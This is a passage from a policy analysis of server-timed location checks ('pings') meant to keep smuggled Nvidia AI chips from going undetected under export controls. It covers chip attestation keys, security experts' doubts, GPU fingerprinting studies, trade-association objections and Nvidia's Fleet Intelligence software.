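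Apart from the legal dates, the only estimates of how long engineers would need are Petrie's and CNAS's range of 18 months to four years, and neither is about pings. Petrie estimated the time to build a licence system, assuming chips already have certain hardware security features, which he calls relatively common. CNAS estimated the time to harden the hardware. No proposal in the table breaks down the time needed to write the location software, set up the landmark servers, install the update on customers' chips and measure how many honest owners fail the location check.

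Petrie's schedule is still a useful comparison. A location check is simpler than his licence because the chip does not have to keep a permanent record of used licences, but it also depends on a network of outside servers and on every customer's internet connection, which makes it harder. Transformer reports a successful demonstration with Nvidia's H100, so a first version within a year looks plausible if the chip maker cooperates. A worldwide service that officials could rely on would take longer, partly because the tests in South-East Asia have not been done yet.

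The CNAS paper called its proposal "implementable immediately," but the firmware and servers were still unfinished when Avellar and Grunewald wrote 21 months later. This isn't strong evidence against CNAS's technical claim, because no law required anyone to do the work and the companies had little reason to hurry. But policymakers should read the phrase as meaning that work could start at once.

The different timetables also affect what should happen when a chip fails the check. Software-based pings could start first, with a failure leading only to a question to the owner or a visit. Under the interview-based plan, automatic penalties would wait until after thorough testing and might require tamper-resistant hardware in future chips. If chip makers began work on that hardware in December 2026, CNAS's range would put its completion between June 2028 and December 2030. Chips sold before then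 would have only their original protection and whatever a firmware update could add.

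## Security engineers on whether a chip can prove its identity

The original protection on Nvidia's AI chips relies on a secret key inside each one, and every ping proposal needs a key like this to sign the chip's replies. Grunewald told Transformer that modern GPUs have a feature that "allows them to cryptographically attest to their identity". The feature exists, but Nvidia designed it to protect its customers' data, and several security specialists doubt that it would withstand an attack by the chip's own owner.

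### What Nvidia built, and for whom

Nvidia's Rob Nertney (2023) explains in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* that, during manufacture, Nvidia burns a different private key into fuses on each H100, keeps the matching public key and destroys every other copy of the private one. A thief would therefore have to get the private keys out of the chips, because Nvidia's records don't contain them. When the chip starts, it checks that Nvidia signed its firmware, and the hardware then blocks any changes to it until the next reset.

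Attestation combines the key with the firmware check:

1. The verifier sends the GPU a random number of at least 128 bits.
2. The GPU puts this number in a report on its firmware and configuration.
3. The GPU signs the report with an attestation key, which it regenerates at every full reset. A certificate signed with the permanent identity key vouches for the attestation key.
4. The verifier follows the certificates back to Nvidia and checks that Nvidia has not revoked any of them.
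5. The verifier compares the reported firmware with Nvidia's reference values.

The random number in Nvidia's attestation serves the same purpose as a landmark server's challenge, so Nvidia already has the signing part of a location check. Comparing the GPU's report with reference values would also let a server reject replies from chips whose firmware has a known flaw. But attestation does not depend on how quickly the GPU answers, and any time the GPU spends preparing and signing its report would loosen the limit on how far away it could be.

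Nvidia describes attestation as a check that a GPU is genuine before anyone trusts it with sensitive data. A typical user is a company that rents a cloud GPU and wants to hide its data from the cloud operator. Nertney lists the goals as preventing the operator from reading or altering the customer's code and data, and stopping basic physical attacks, such as eavesdropping on connections between components. He says "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service are out of scope.

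Nvidia's August 2025 white paper on the H100's generation and its successor, Blackwell, contains the same exclusions. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes similar protection for the newer Rubin chips, with up to 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one security boundary.

The denial-of-service exclusion hardly matters for a location check, since an owner who cuts a chip off only makes it miss its ping. The exclusion of physical attacks matters much more. Nvidia already treats the operator as a possible snoop, but its 2025 white paper also lists restricted entry and vetted technicians among the layers of a secure system, and a smuggler would control the entry and employ the technicians. Nvidia makes no promise that such an owner couldn't extract a key, though the exclusion does not prove that he could.

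### How much outsiders can verify

Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that the key is very small and difficult to remove because it is on the chip itself. He was relying on Nvidia's public documents, which leave a good deal out. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to reconstruct the system from scattered disclosures. Only a piece of driver software was open source, and the paper offers reasoned guesses about what the researchers could not test. They reported their security findings to Nvidia. A regulator would need much better access than the researchers had before relying on the key.

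Academic researchers have also subverted the attestation process of Intel's TDX, one of the CPU protections that Nvidia's confidential-computing mode can depend on. Chip makers designed these protections for data centres with a trustworthy operator, but many customers use them because they don't want to trust the operator. An export check couldn't assume a trustworthy operator either. However, the attack targeted the CPU's attestation, and a landmark server could verify the GPU's signature without that. The interview-based plan is more exposed because it runs the verification program on the CPU.

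*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers delay checks feasible in the near term but rates attestation on AI chips as still needing research before governments could rely on it. Because delay checks depend on attestation, both ratings can hold only if early checks are modest ones that help inspectors decide where to look. The paper also considers current protections better suited to tasks on a single GPU than to monitoring a whole training run. This favours location checks, which test each chip separately.

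*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly concludes that location checks built into chips are technically straightforward but would probably have security flaws. The main concern is that an owner could extract a chip's key and use it to make another chip answer in the first one's place. One alternative is a separate security device fitted next to the chip, which might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Technicians would need access to each chip to install the device, so it could protect chips in cooperative data centres but not those already smuggled.

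### Rohlf's objection to the CNAS and RAND papers

Chris Rohlf (2024) questioned the security of such mechanisms in April 2024, three months after CNAS and RAND published their papers. He has worked in cybersecurity since 2003, including on finding and exploiting software flaws, according to *Chris Rohlf*, a profile by CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where he is a non-resident fellow. CSIS's *AI, Cybersecurity, and Securing Model Weights with Miles Brundage and Chris Rohlf* introduces him as a security engineer at Meta.

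Rohlf was writing about licences and usage limits, which he compared to the digital locks that media companies put on films and music. He argued that any such mechanism "must be near perfect to provide long term value". A state that wanted to defeat it could buy many chips to study, analyse their firmware and try to steal the source code. It would also invest far more than anyone spends on unlocking iPhones, which CNAS cited as an example of successful hardware security. The chip maker would have trouble delivering repairs to hardware that an adversary held.

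Rohlf's most important point is that extracting a different key from every chip takes more effort as the number of chips grows, while an attacker who finds a software flaw shared by all the chips can use it on every one with little extra effort. Designers therefore have to protect the shared software as well as each chip's key. Rohlf also argued that the mechanism would be worthless unless every sufficiently powerful GPU had it, because an adversary would use the ones that didn't.

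The case for requiring near perfection is weaker for pings than for usage limits, because a location check can help investigators even if it misses some diverted chips. Incomplete coverage also does less harm, because a registry would show which chips lack the check and BIS could inspect those more often.

But the argument about shared flaws applies fully to location checks. A smuggling group that found such a flaw could pass every check, and officials would see only good replies. If officials had cut back inspections because of those results, they might be worse off than with no check.

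Neither CNAS nor RAND seems to have replied to Rohlf directly. In December 2024, CNAS conceded that existing technologies "must be significantly hardened to defend against well-resourced attackers", and that the defences needed would depend on which of its three adversarial contexts applied. It also suggested that expiring licences could force owners to install security updates, which partly answers Rohlf's point about repairs. A ping without a licence gives owners less reason to update, although a server could fail any chip that reports old firmware. CNAS did not say how much hardening location checks would need before they could start.

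### The questions hardware-security academics left open

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* has ten authors, six of whom are academics who work on hardware security at universities in the United States, Singapore and the Netherlands. The other four include Petrie, Aidan O'Gara of Oxford and RAND fellow Gabriel Kulp. The group wrote the paper after the August 2024 workshop, which the Center for AI Safety organised.

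O'Gara and colleagues identify three things an attacker could target to fool a location check: the reply time, the landmark servers and the chip. They would protect the timing and the servers with many well-secured landmarks and repeated measurements. More landmarks would not help if an owner had extracted a chip's key. O'Gara and colleagues write that the check can succeed only if owners cannot read the keys in their own chips.

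Five of their eight open questions about location verification are familiar ones about regional accuracy, converting delays into positions, false alarms, scale, and data centres that keep their chips off the internet. They also ask whether satellite links would be secure and cheap enough to use instead of the internet, and how operators can protect landmark servers from attacks that overload them. The only question about the chip's identity is how secure memory can keep owners from reading the chip's key, and answers to the other seven would be worth little without a good answer to this one.

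In a separate discussion of tampering, O'Gara and colleagues explain why existing products don't settle whether a chip can prove its identity. Chip security has mostly protected users from outsiders, but an export check has to withstand the users themselves. The secure memory and protected processing areas on today's chips therefore need testing against attacks by their own users, and an export rule would make them a more attractive target. Some of the equipment used to attack chips is also getting cheaper.

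Much of the research on stronger protection deals with smart cards and other small, low-power devices. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so any sealed enclosure has to let a lot of heat out. The enclosure could also prevent repairs, and a false tamper alarm could interrupt a training run. Realistic tests may need the chip makers' help. Without that help, the paper suggests starting with FPGAs, chips with reconfigurable circuits.

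None of this shows that an owner can extract an H100's key. These academics say nobody has yet tested the components thoroughly enough against an owner who tries to, which is a strong reason to test them but a weaker reason to reject pings.

### Recognising a chip without a stored key

O'Gara and colleagues discuss a form of protection that would derive a key from tiny manufacturing differences in a chip's enclosure, so that tampering with the enclosure would destroy the key. Tee and Happel apply a related idea to the GPU itself. No two GPUs are physically identical, and a program can measure some of the differences. An earlier study, *Drawn Apart*, used variations in speed among a GPU's execution units to recognise devices on the web, where such fingerprints can help companies track users.

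Under Tee and Happel's proposal, somebody would record a set of fingerprints for each chip before it is sold. Each fingerprint would be the chip's response to a different random number, called a seed. A landmark server would later send one of those seeds, time the response and compare it with the recorded fingerprint. The server would use each seed only once, so an owner could not reuse an old response.

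The test program makes the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip, and a seed value changes the conditions of the race. The researchers rented 24 Nvidia H200s through the cloud service vast.ai and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs as reference fingerprints and checked whether the other two were closest to a fingerprint from the right chip.

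Tee and Happel identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single run, and every time when they used the better match from two runs. In a separate test on eight GPUs with 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints, as the scheme requires.

This is a good result for a first attempt, but 24 chips is a very small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the paired runs extends down to 98.5%, so the true error rate could be as high as 1.5%, or 1,500 failures per round of checks on 100,000 chips. The system in the test also had to pick the best match among the 24 chips, whereas a regulator has to decide whether to accept a reply as coming from one particular chip. The regulator would need to know how often the system accepts the wrong chip when it isn't forced to pick a match.

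The program's speed is a bigger problem for a location check. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, far longer than the 200 ms at which a reply stops ruling out any location. The server would have to subtract the running time, and an error of just 1%, or 29 ms, would change the distance limit by 2,900 km at fibre speed. For a server in Seoul to rule out China, the reply's travel time has to be under 3.9 ms, which is 0.13% of the running time. Tee and Happel recognise that the running time has to be consistent, and that an owner who could produce the fingerprint faster than expected could make the chip appear closer than it is. They do not report how much the running time varied.

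| | Stored key | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| What identifies the chip | A secret number in its fuses | Physical differences from manufacturing |
| What the server needs | A public key, which can safely become known | Expected answers, which have to stay secret |
| Time to answer | Under 1 ms, by the LessWrong post's guess | About 2.9 seconds |
| Preparation | The manufacturer installs the key | Several runs per chip for every future seed |
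| Main security question | Can the owner extract the key? | Can the owner predict the answer or produce it too quickly? |

Recording a chip's fingerprints in advance would take about an hour and 40 minutes, assuming weekly checks for five years (260 seeds) and eight runs per seed, as in the test. Chips already in use would miss this step unless someone trustworthy could get access to them.

Tee and Happel also want to know whether fingerprints stay the same as chips age, travel, heat up and restart. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, by Faruk and Taylan Alpay, reports some encouraging evidence from a different fingerprint, a map of how long each part of a GPU takes to reach its memory. On an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, the map barely changed over six hours at full load, but the study did not cover shipping or ageing.

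The Alpays' perfect score at telling chips apart is also easy to overrate, because they compared an RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000, different products with different numbers of processing units. Tee and Happel's test distinguished chips of the same model. The Alpays acknowledge that their own test does not show their method can do this, and they cite earlier research for it.

The Alpays' location test also does not prove that the GPU itself answered the timed messages. With 168 usable landmarks, they placed a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, within 44 km of its claimed data centre. However, the messages went to a network port on the host computer, and the GPU's fingerprint came from a separate measurement. A digital seal on the combined record only reveals later changes to it. To locate the GPU itself, each timed reply would have to include the fingerprint, which brings back the problem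 of speed. The Alpays say their method is not tamper-proof and present it mainly as a check for cooperative hosts.

For now, a fingerprint is more promising as a second form of identification than as a replacement for the key. A server could ping the chip with a quick signed challenge to estimate its maximum distance, and occasionally request a fingerprint to help confirm that the key is still in the right chip. The fingerprint check is slow and would not prove where the chip was, but it could make a copied key less useful.

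### Good enough for ordinary smugglers?

Avellar and Grunewald answer these doubts much as IAPS did in 2024, arguing that a check need only make evasion harder, not impossible. They would use pings first, then video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong.

This is a reasonable answer to the claim that a state could extract a key with enough effort. A small reseller is unlikely to have the necessary laboratory, and a large group would have to repeat the work on every chip. It is a poor answer to Rohlf's point about shared flaws, because a capable group could find one and let ordinary smugglers use it. A forged reply would also look normal, so it would not trigger an inspection. Some inspections would therefore have to be random, including at sites where every chip passes.

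Attack tests would help establish the cost of evasion. Independent engineers would need the same access as an owner, time to look for shared software flaws as well as physical ones, and permission to report their conclusions without publishing a method. The most important result would be the cost of defeating the thousandth chip, since the first attack will always be expensive. Regulators could compare that cost with a smuggler's gross profit, which is about $9,000 per chip by Grunewald and Fist's figures. *New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for proposals on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar request for a prototype that is accurate to within roughly 100–500 km, resists sophisticated deception and works across data centres.

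Field tests could show whether chips that pass the ping test are where they appear to be. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners at short notice to send back particular chips, which they rate as highly effective. If officials picked 300 passing chips at random and accounted for every one, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of passing chips had gone missing. To get below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000. Smugglers move chips in batches, so the sample would have to cover many sites.

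Seized chips would also provide evidence. Investigators who found a diverted chip could look up its ping history to see whether it had stopped responding or kept passing after it was moved. A few chips that kept passing would show that someone had defeated the check. If all the seized chips had stopped responding, that would be weaker evidence that the check works, because the smugglers who could forge replies would also be the hardest to catch.

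## Chip makers, trade groups and the working demonstrations

Chip makers are best placed to run such tests, since they write the firmware and have customers worldwide. Nvidia conceded in 2025 that it could develop location software, but it did not endorse the Chip Security Act. A trade association it belongs to called the proposed mechanisms "potentially infeasible". In November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign customers to use its own location software.

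### What Nvidia conceded

In May 2025 AI Frontiers reported that Nvidia had acknowledged it would be technically feasible to develop a system for sending "limited telemetry", including a chip's location and configuration. Telemetry is data that a device automatically sends about its own condition. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund treats the statement as an admission that location verification is feasible. The statement shows that Nvidia saw no basic obstacle to building such a system. But a cooperative owner's chip can report its location in many ways, while an export check also has to catch an owner who wants to hide it, and Nvidia's quoted words don't cover that case.

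According to Newsroom America, Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the Act's tracking measures with "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm the remark. Foster cosponsored the bill, so he is not a neutral witness. The bill also allows site inspections and company attestations, so the remark is little evidence of how well Nvidia expected a ping to work.

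### Pings and kill switches

Nvidia's best-known objection, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), doesn't discuss pings. According to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia*, David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote it, and China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips had backdoors. Reber objects to controls that could disable a GPU without its user's knowledge and consent. He compares them to a car dealership keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Like CNAS, he uses the Clipper chip as a warning.

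This is a serious argument against remote shutdown, because a flaw in the mechanism could stop the work of every customer who depends on the chips. A server-timed ping can't stop their work. Burga also argued in Semiconductor Engineering that verification "doesn't really add a new attack surface" but that remote shutdown could create new vulnerabilities. He slightly understates the risk from pings, since any new program that answers outside messages may contain flaws, but companies already accept that risk when they run ordinary monitoring software.

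| Objection | Server-timed ping | Remote disabling |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could stop a customer's work | Does not apply, unless a licence or penalty is added | Applies fully |
| New code could contain security flaws | Applies, as with other monitoring software | Applies, with worse consequences |
| A bad connection could hurt an honest owner | Leads to questions or an inspection | Could halt the data centre |
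| Foreign customers might distrust US chips | Applies | Applies more strongly |

Consent is harder to settle. Reber accepts "optional software features, controlled by the user", and the Action Fund quotes that phrase in defence of pings but leaves out the word "optional". A location check fits Reber's description if a data centre chooses to install it, but not if the data centre must install it to keep buying chips, even when the owner knows exactly what the software does.

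The Action Fund answers the Clipper comparison better by pointing out that Clipper, besides having a back door, needed special hardware and used secret algorithms, whereas a ping could run on published software that customers could inspect. That should reassure customers worried about their data, but it may not reassure a foreign government that doesn't want Washington to know where its chips are. Transformer suggests that Nvidia sees backdoors and tracking as the same commercial problem, because it could lose the trust of overseas customers over either.

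### The trade associations' case

In July 2025 seven trade associations, including the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, wrote to the leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the Chip Security Act. Before Congress required any technology, they wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead a review of feasibility and standards, and Congress to give the enforcement agencies more resources.

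Their strongest point was that nobody had validated the method "at a global deployment scale" or shown that it was reliable and could withstand attack. They argued that demonstrations in controlled settings don't reproduce the difficulties of tracking tens of millions of chips and servers, many of them already in use. Even if only 0.1% of 20 million chips wrongly failed, a single round of checks would give companies 20,000 false alarms, though many would share a cause.

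The associations also pointed out that many data centres have intermittent internet access or none, so their chips could not answer a ping on demand. A Chinese company can also use chips abroad without moving them, either by logging in remotely or by sending staff across the border, and a ping would show those chips where they should be. Pings alone are therefore not enough, but that is a weak reason to leave smuggled chips unchecked. BIS has since adopted separate rules on remote access.

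The associations warned that rushed requirements could introduce vulnerabilities and undermine customers' confidence in American technology. TechNet later added that rules that seem to extend US control over foreign infrastructure could encourage countries to keep their data and computing at home. The Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, made a narrower argument in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. It accepted that companies may have "valid commercial reasons" for location verification but opposed a government mandate, an objection that better accuracy would not address.

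The July letter says less about liability. It complains of burdensome notification and reporting duties but does not discuss lawsuits or penalties. Chip makers still have reason to worry about liability, because they are not allowed to ignore warning signs of diversion, and regular pings would produce many possible ones, most of them probably innocent. They might reasonably want BIS to state how quickly they must investigate a failed check and when they have done enough.

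The wording became harsher in March 2026, when the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) rejected mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". That phrase fits a new circuit better than the bill, which from the start had also allowed software and physical security. The industry was divided over the Act, and NBC News reported in June 2026 that a group of companies had written in support of it and disputed the claim that it would hurt American sales abroad.

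### Who has to test first

The Action Fund calls the demand for global validation a "Catch-22" because the associations oppose deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as evidence that the method won't work. It also accuses them of delaying for profit, since chip companies earn money on every chip wherever it ends up.

The associations' argument holds for global scale, since no laboratory can show how millions of chips in hundreds of data centres will behave. But they also asked for common standards and real-world tests, and a pilot could provide both without a law. The lack of a pilot counts against both sides. Supporters were asking Congress to require a method with no published field results on AI chips. The associations represented companies that could have produced such results, but they offered no trial in their letter.

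A mandate that started without penalties would also produce the evidence the associations wanted, but it would not meet their objection to government control.

Offline data centres could still comply with the Act because, as the Action Fund points out, it would also accept on-site audits, or certifications by a company with US headquarters that keeps secure control of the chips. But pings would not work at these sites, and audits have failed before. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was using chips that smugglers had installed in data centres abroad and then shipped to China after inspectors had cleared them.

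### The H100 demonstration

Supporters' best evidence against the charge that pings are untested is a demonstration on Nvidia's H100. Three supporters or reporters mention one, but their accounts contain remarkably little detail:

| Account | What it adds | Builder named? | Chips, distances and error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation for American Innovation | A small team built it in a few weeks with off-the-shelf software | No | Only a general accuracy claim for pings |
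| Transformer | The landmarks were servers from Google Cloud Run | No | None |
| Action Fund | "Working prototypes" exist | No | None for the prototypes |

All three may be describing the same demonstration, although the Action Fund uses the plural. The Foundation for American Innovation calls the team data-centre security experts, but also quotes them describing themselves as "generalist software engineers". The second description would make the work seem more feasible, because it implies that the job doesn't need rare skills.

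The demonstration used the H100's existing identity feature in a timed exchange, so Nvidia did not have to redesign the chip. It is therefore hard to sustain the claim that location checks need years of new hardware development, at least when the chips' owners cooperate. Transformer mentions that objection, which is based on the two to three years that major changes to a chip's architecture usually take.

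"Working prototype" could mean a test on one chip near one server or on a hundred chips in ten countries, so the phrase doesn't establish that the check works at scale or how often it fails. No error rate appears to have been published. Anyone judging the result would need to know at least how long the H100 took to sign, how far it was from each landmark, and how many attempts failed.

Google Cloud Run lets customers select the region where their small programs run, but Google chooses the machine. The exact building in Singapore that holds the landmark server matters little for showing that a chip in Malaysia is not in China, but it matters more for a claim of accuracy to within a few dozen miles.

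Renting servers this way could save money. According to Transformer, IAPS estimates 100–500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5–12.5 million annually, and thinks implementation could take as little as six months. That annual cost is far more than the $1 million IAPS had estimated for several years of a smaller network. Transformer also says the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. If this figure comes from IAPS's earlier estimate, it originally referred to the servers.

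### Where the 50 miles might come from

The Action Fund says that a ping can determine a chip's location "within ~50 miles" (about 80 km), but does not connect the figure to the H100 prototypes or to any other test. The Foundation for American Innovation gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles.

The nearest published results are Kohls and Diaz's median errors, which convert to 37 miles for real servers and 64 miles in simulations. Fifty miles falls between them, which may be a coincidence. Neither result would establish how accurate a check on GPUs would be.

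The figure "within ~50 miles" is probably a typical error at best, but it reads like a limit that nearly every estimate would meet. The interview-based plan's "within a 100km radius" reads the same way.

So 50 miles is a plausible typical error in a region with many servers and good connections, and an unsupported promise anywhere else.

### Companies with something to sell

GeoComply, which sells location and device analytics, has an obvious interest in a law that requires location checks. In February 2026, it and the American Security Fund, an advocacy group, published *The Chip Security Act*, which urges Congress to pass the bill. The paper acknowledges that cables don't follow straight lines and that congestion and data-centre networks add delay. It says "a well-designed system" would improve accuracy and detect sophisticated deception, but gives no test results to support this. It also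 calls the chip's private key "unextractable", a claim chip security specialists aren't prepared to make.

GeoComply's technology is on more than 200 million devices. The paper also cites US sanctions enforcement as a precedent, because the Treasury recommends that online financial companies use geolocation data to avoid serving people in sanctioned countries. This shows that regulators can work with imperfect location data. But phones and laptops can use satellite positioning, and GeoComply and the American Security Fund themselves say that AI chips need a different method. Experience with millions of phones is therefore little evidence of how often a GPU in Johor would fail a ping.

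Several of the engineers in Semiconductor Engineering's 2025 article work for companies that sell chip security, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, though that doesn't make them wrong. Scott Best of Rambus described a chip whose security processor measures its distance from authenticated servers every time it starts. This suits the detection of smuggling quite well, because a chip has to be switched off to be moved and would be measured again when it restarts. But because the chip takes the measurement itself, Best's design needs the stronger hardware protection that CNAS wanted for chip-timed checks.

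Mark Tehranipoor, a University of Florida professor and co-founder of Caspia Technologies, described a system in which neighbouring machines ping each other to detect when one is removed. This is good for privacy because the system reveals only whether the machines are still together, not where they are. It would catch someone who removed a few servers from a large data centre, but it might have missed the Malaysian smuggler, who moved all 2,400 chips.

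The most sceptical engineer in the article was Mike Borza of Synopsys, which makes chip-design software. He warned of "huge costs", extra power use and maps of wireless devices that soon go out of date, and thought people who wanted to keep their devices running could easily defeat such controls. Most of these objections concern continuous radio tracking, or geofencing. A data-centre GPU has no battery to drain and a landmark server doesn't need a map of wifi hotspots, but his point about motivated owners also applies to pings.

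Cost estimates also depend heavily on the product. Erik Wood of Infineon found in 2020 that location tracking with secure rooms for final programming and testing would make a $2 microcontroller cost $5, so Infineon relied on a cryptographic proof of origin instead. A few extra dollars would be trivial for an AI chip that costs around $25,000. Infineon's proof shows who made a chip but not where it is, though locating a chip by ping first requires a proof of that kind.

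Maarten Bron of Keysight, which makes test equipment, raised the problem of retired data-centre hardware, which the think tanks mostly pass over. If someone recovered a retired chip's identity, another chip might be able to use it. Landmark operators would therefore need to know when a chip leaves service and then stop accepting its keys.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a planned project in which the vendor builds a verification system and a government-funded institute tries to break it. The institute will write the test plan without showing it to Lucid in advance, and the results, including negative ones, will be published under a protocol agreed beforehand. One target is to detect an unauthorised change in the GPUs' location. The target for power measurements allows an error of at most 10%, but the location target has no numerical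 threshold, so the result will depend heavily on how far the testers move the chips.

### Nvidia's own software

In December 2025 Nvidia said it was developing optional software that data centres could install to monitor their GPUs. The software would estimate location from communication delays to Nvidia's servers, according to *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today. This is good evidence that Nvidia could add a delay-based check to chips already on the market, but it does not show how accurate the check is or whether an owner could deceive it.

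Nvidia talked more readily about maintenance than smuggling. Its statement to Tom's Hardware for *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* mentioned the "health and inventory" of a customer's chips but did not confirm that the software could locate them. Nvidia also told CNBC, in a report reposted by Vietnam Star, that "there is no kill switch" and that the software only sends data to Nvidia. It planned to publish the source code for outside researchers to examine. According to TechInformed, the location feature would come first to Blackwell chips, which have stronger attestation than the H100's generation, while Nvidia explored options for older chips.

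The software, called Fleet Intelligence, was optional at first. A year later, on 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the announcement came the day before chief executive Jensen Huang was due to face questions in Congress, and cites Bloomberg's description of the programme as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

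Huang also changed his account of smuggling. In 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", Transformer reported. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

The new requirement covers the cloud fronts in Grunewald and Fist's simulation better than the shell companies. If Nvidia compares the readings with its sales records, a front that rents out some of its chips and sends the rest to China would have to account for all of them. A shell company that buys from a reseller and never claims to be a cloud provider would fall outside the requirement. Nvidia says it will continue to visit customers' sites after shipment.

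Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says Fleet Intelligence assesses their location using communication delays and other server data. The fleet is under 1% of the tens of millions of chips and servers in the trade associations' letter, and smaller than Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2024 alone. But it is far larger than any published test of pings on AI chips. Nvidia's announcement doesn't include an accuracy figure, a failure rate or the number of these GPUs whose locations have been verified.

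Nvidia could answer much of the associations' complaint by publishing those numbers by country. The numbers would be most informative about false alarms, since the customers who installed the software voluntarily had little reason to cheat. Some of the neoclouds that now have to install it will be reluctant, so their results will be a harder test.
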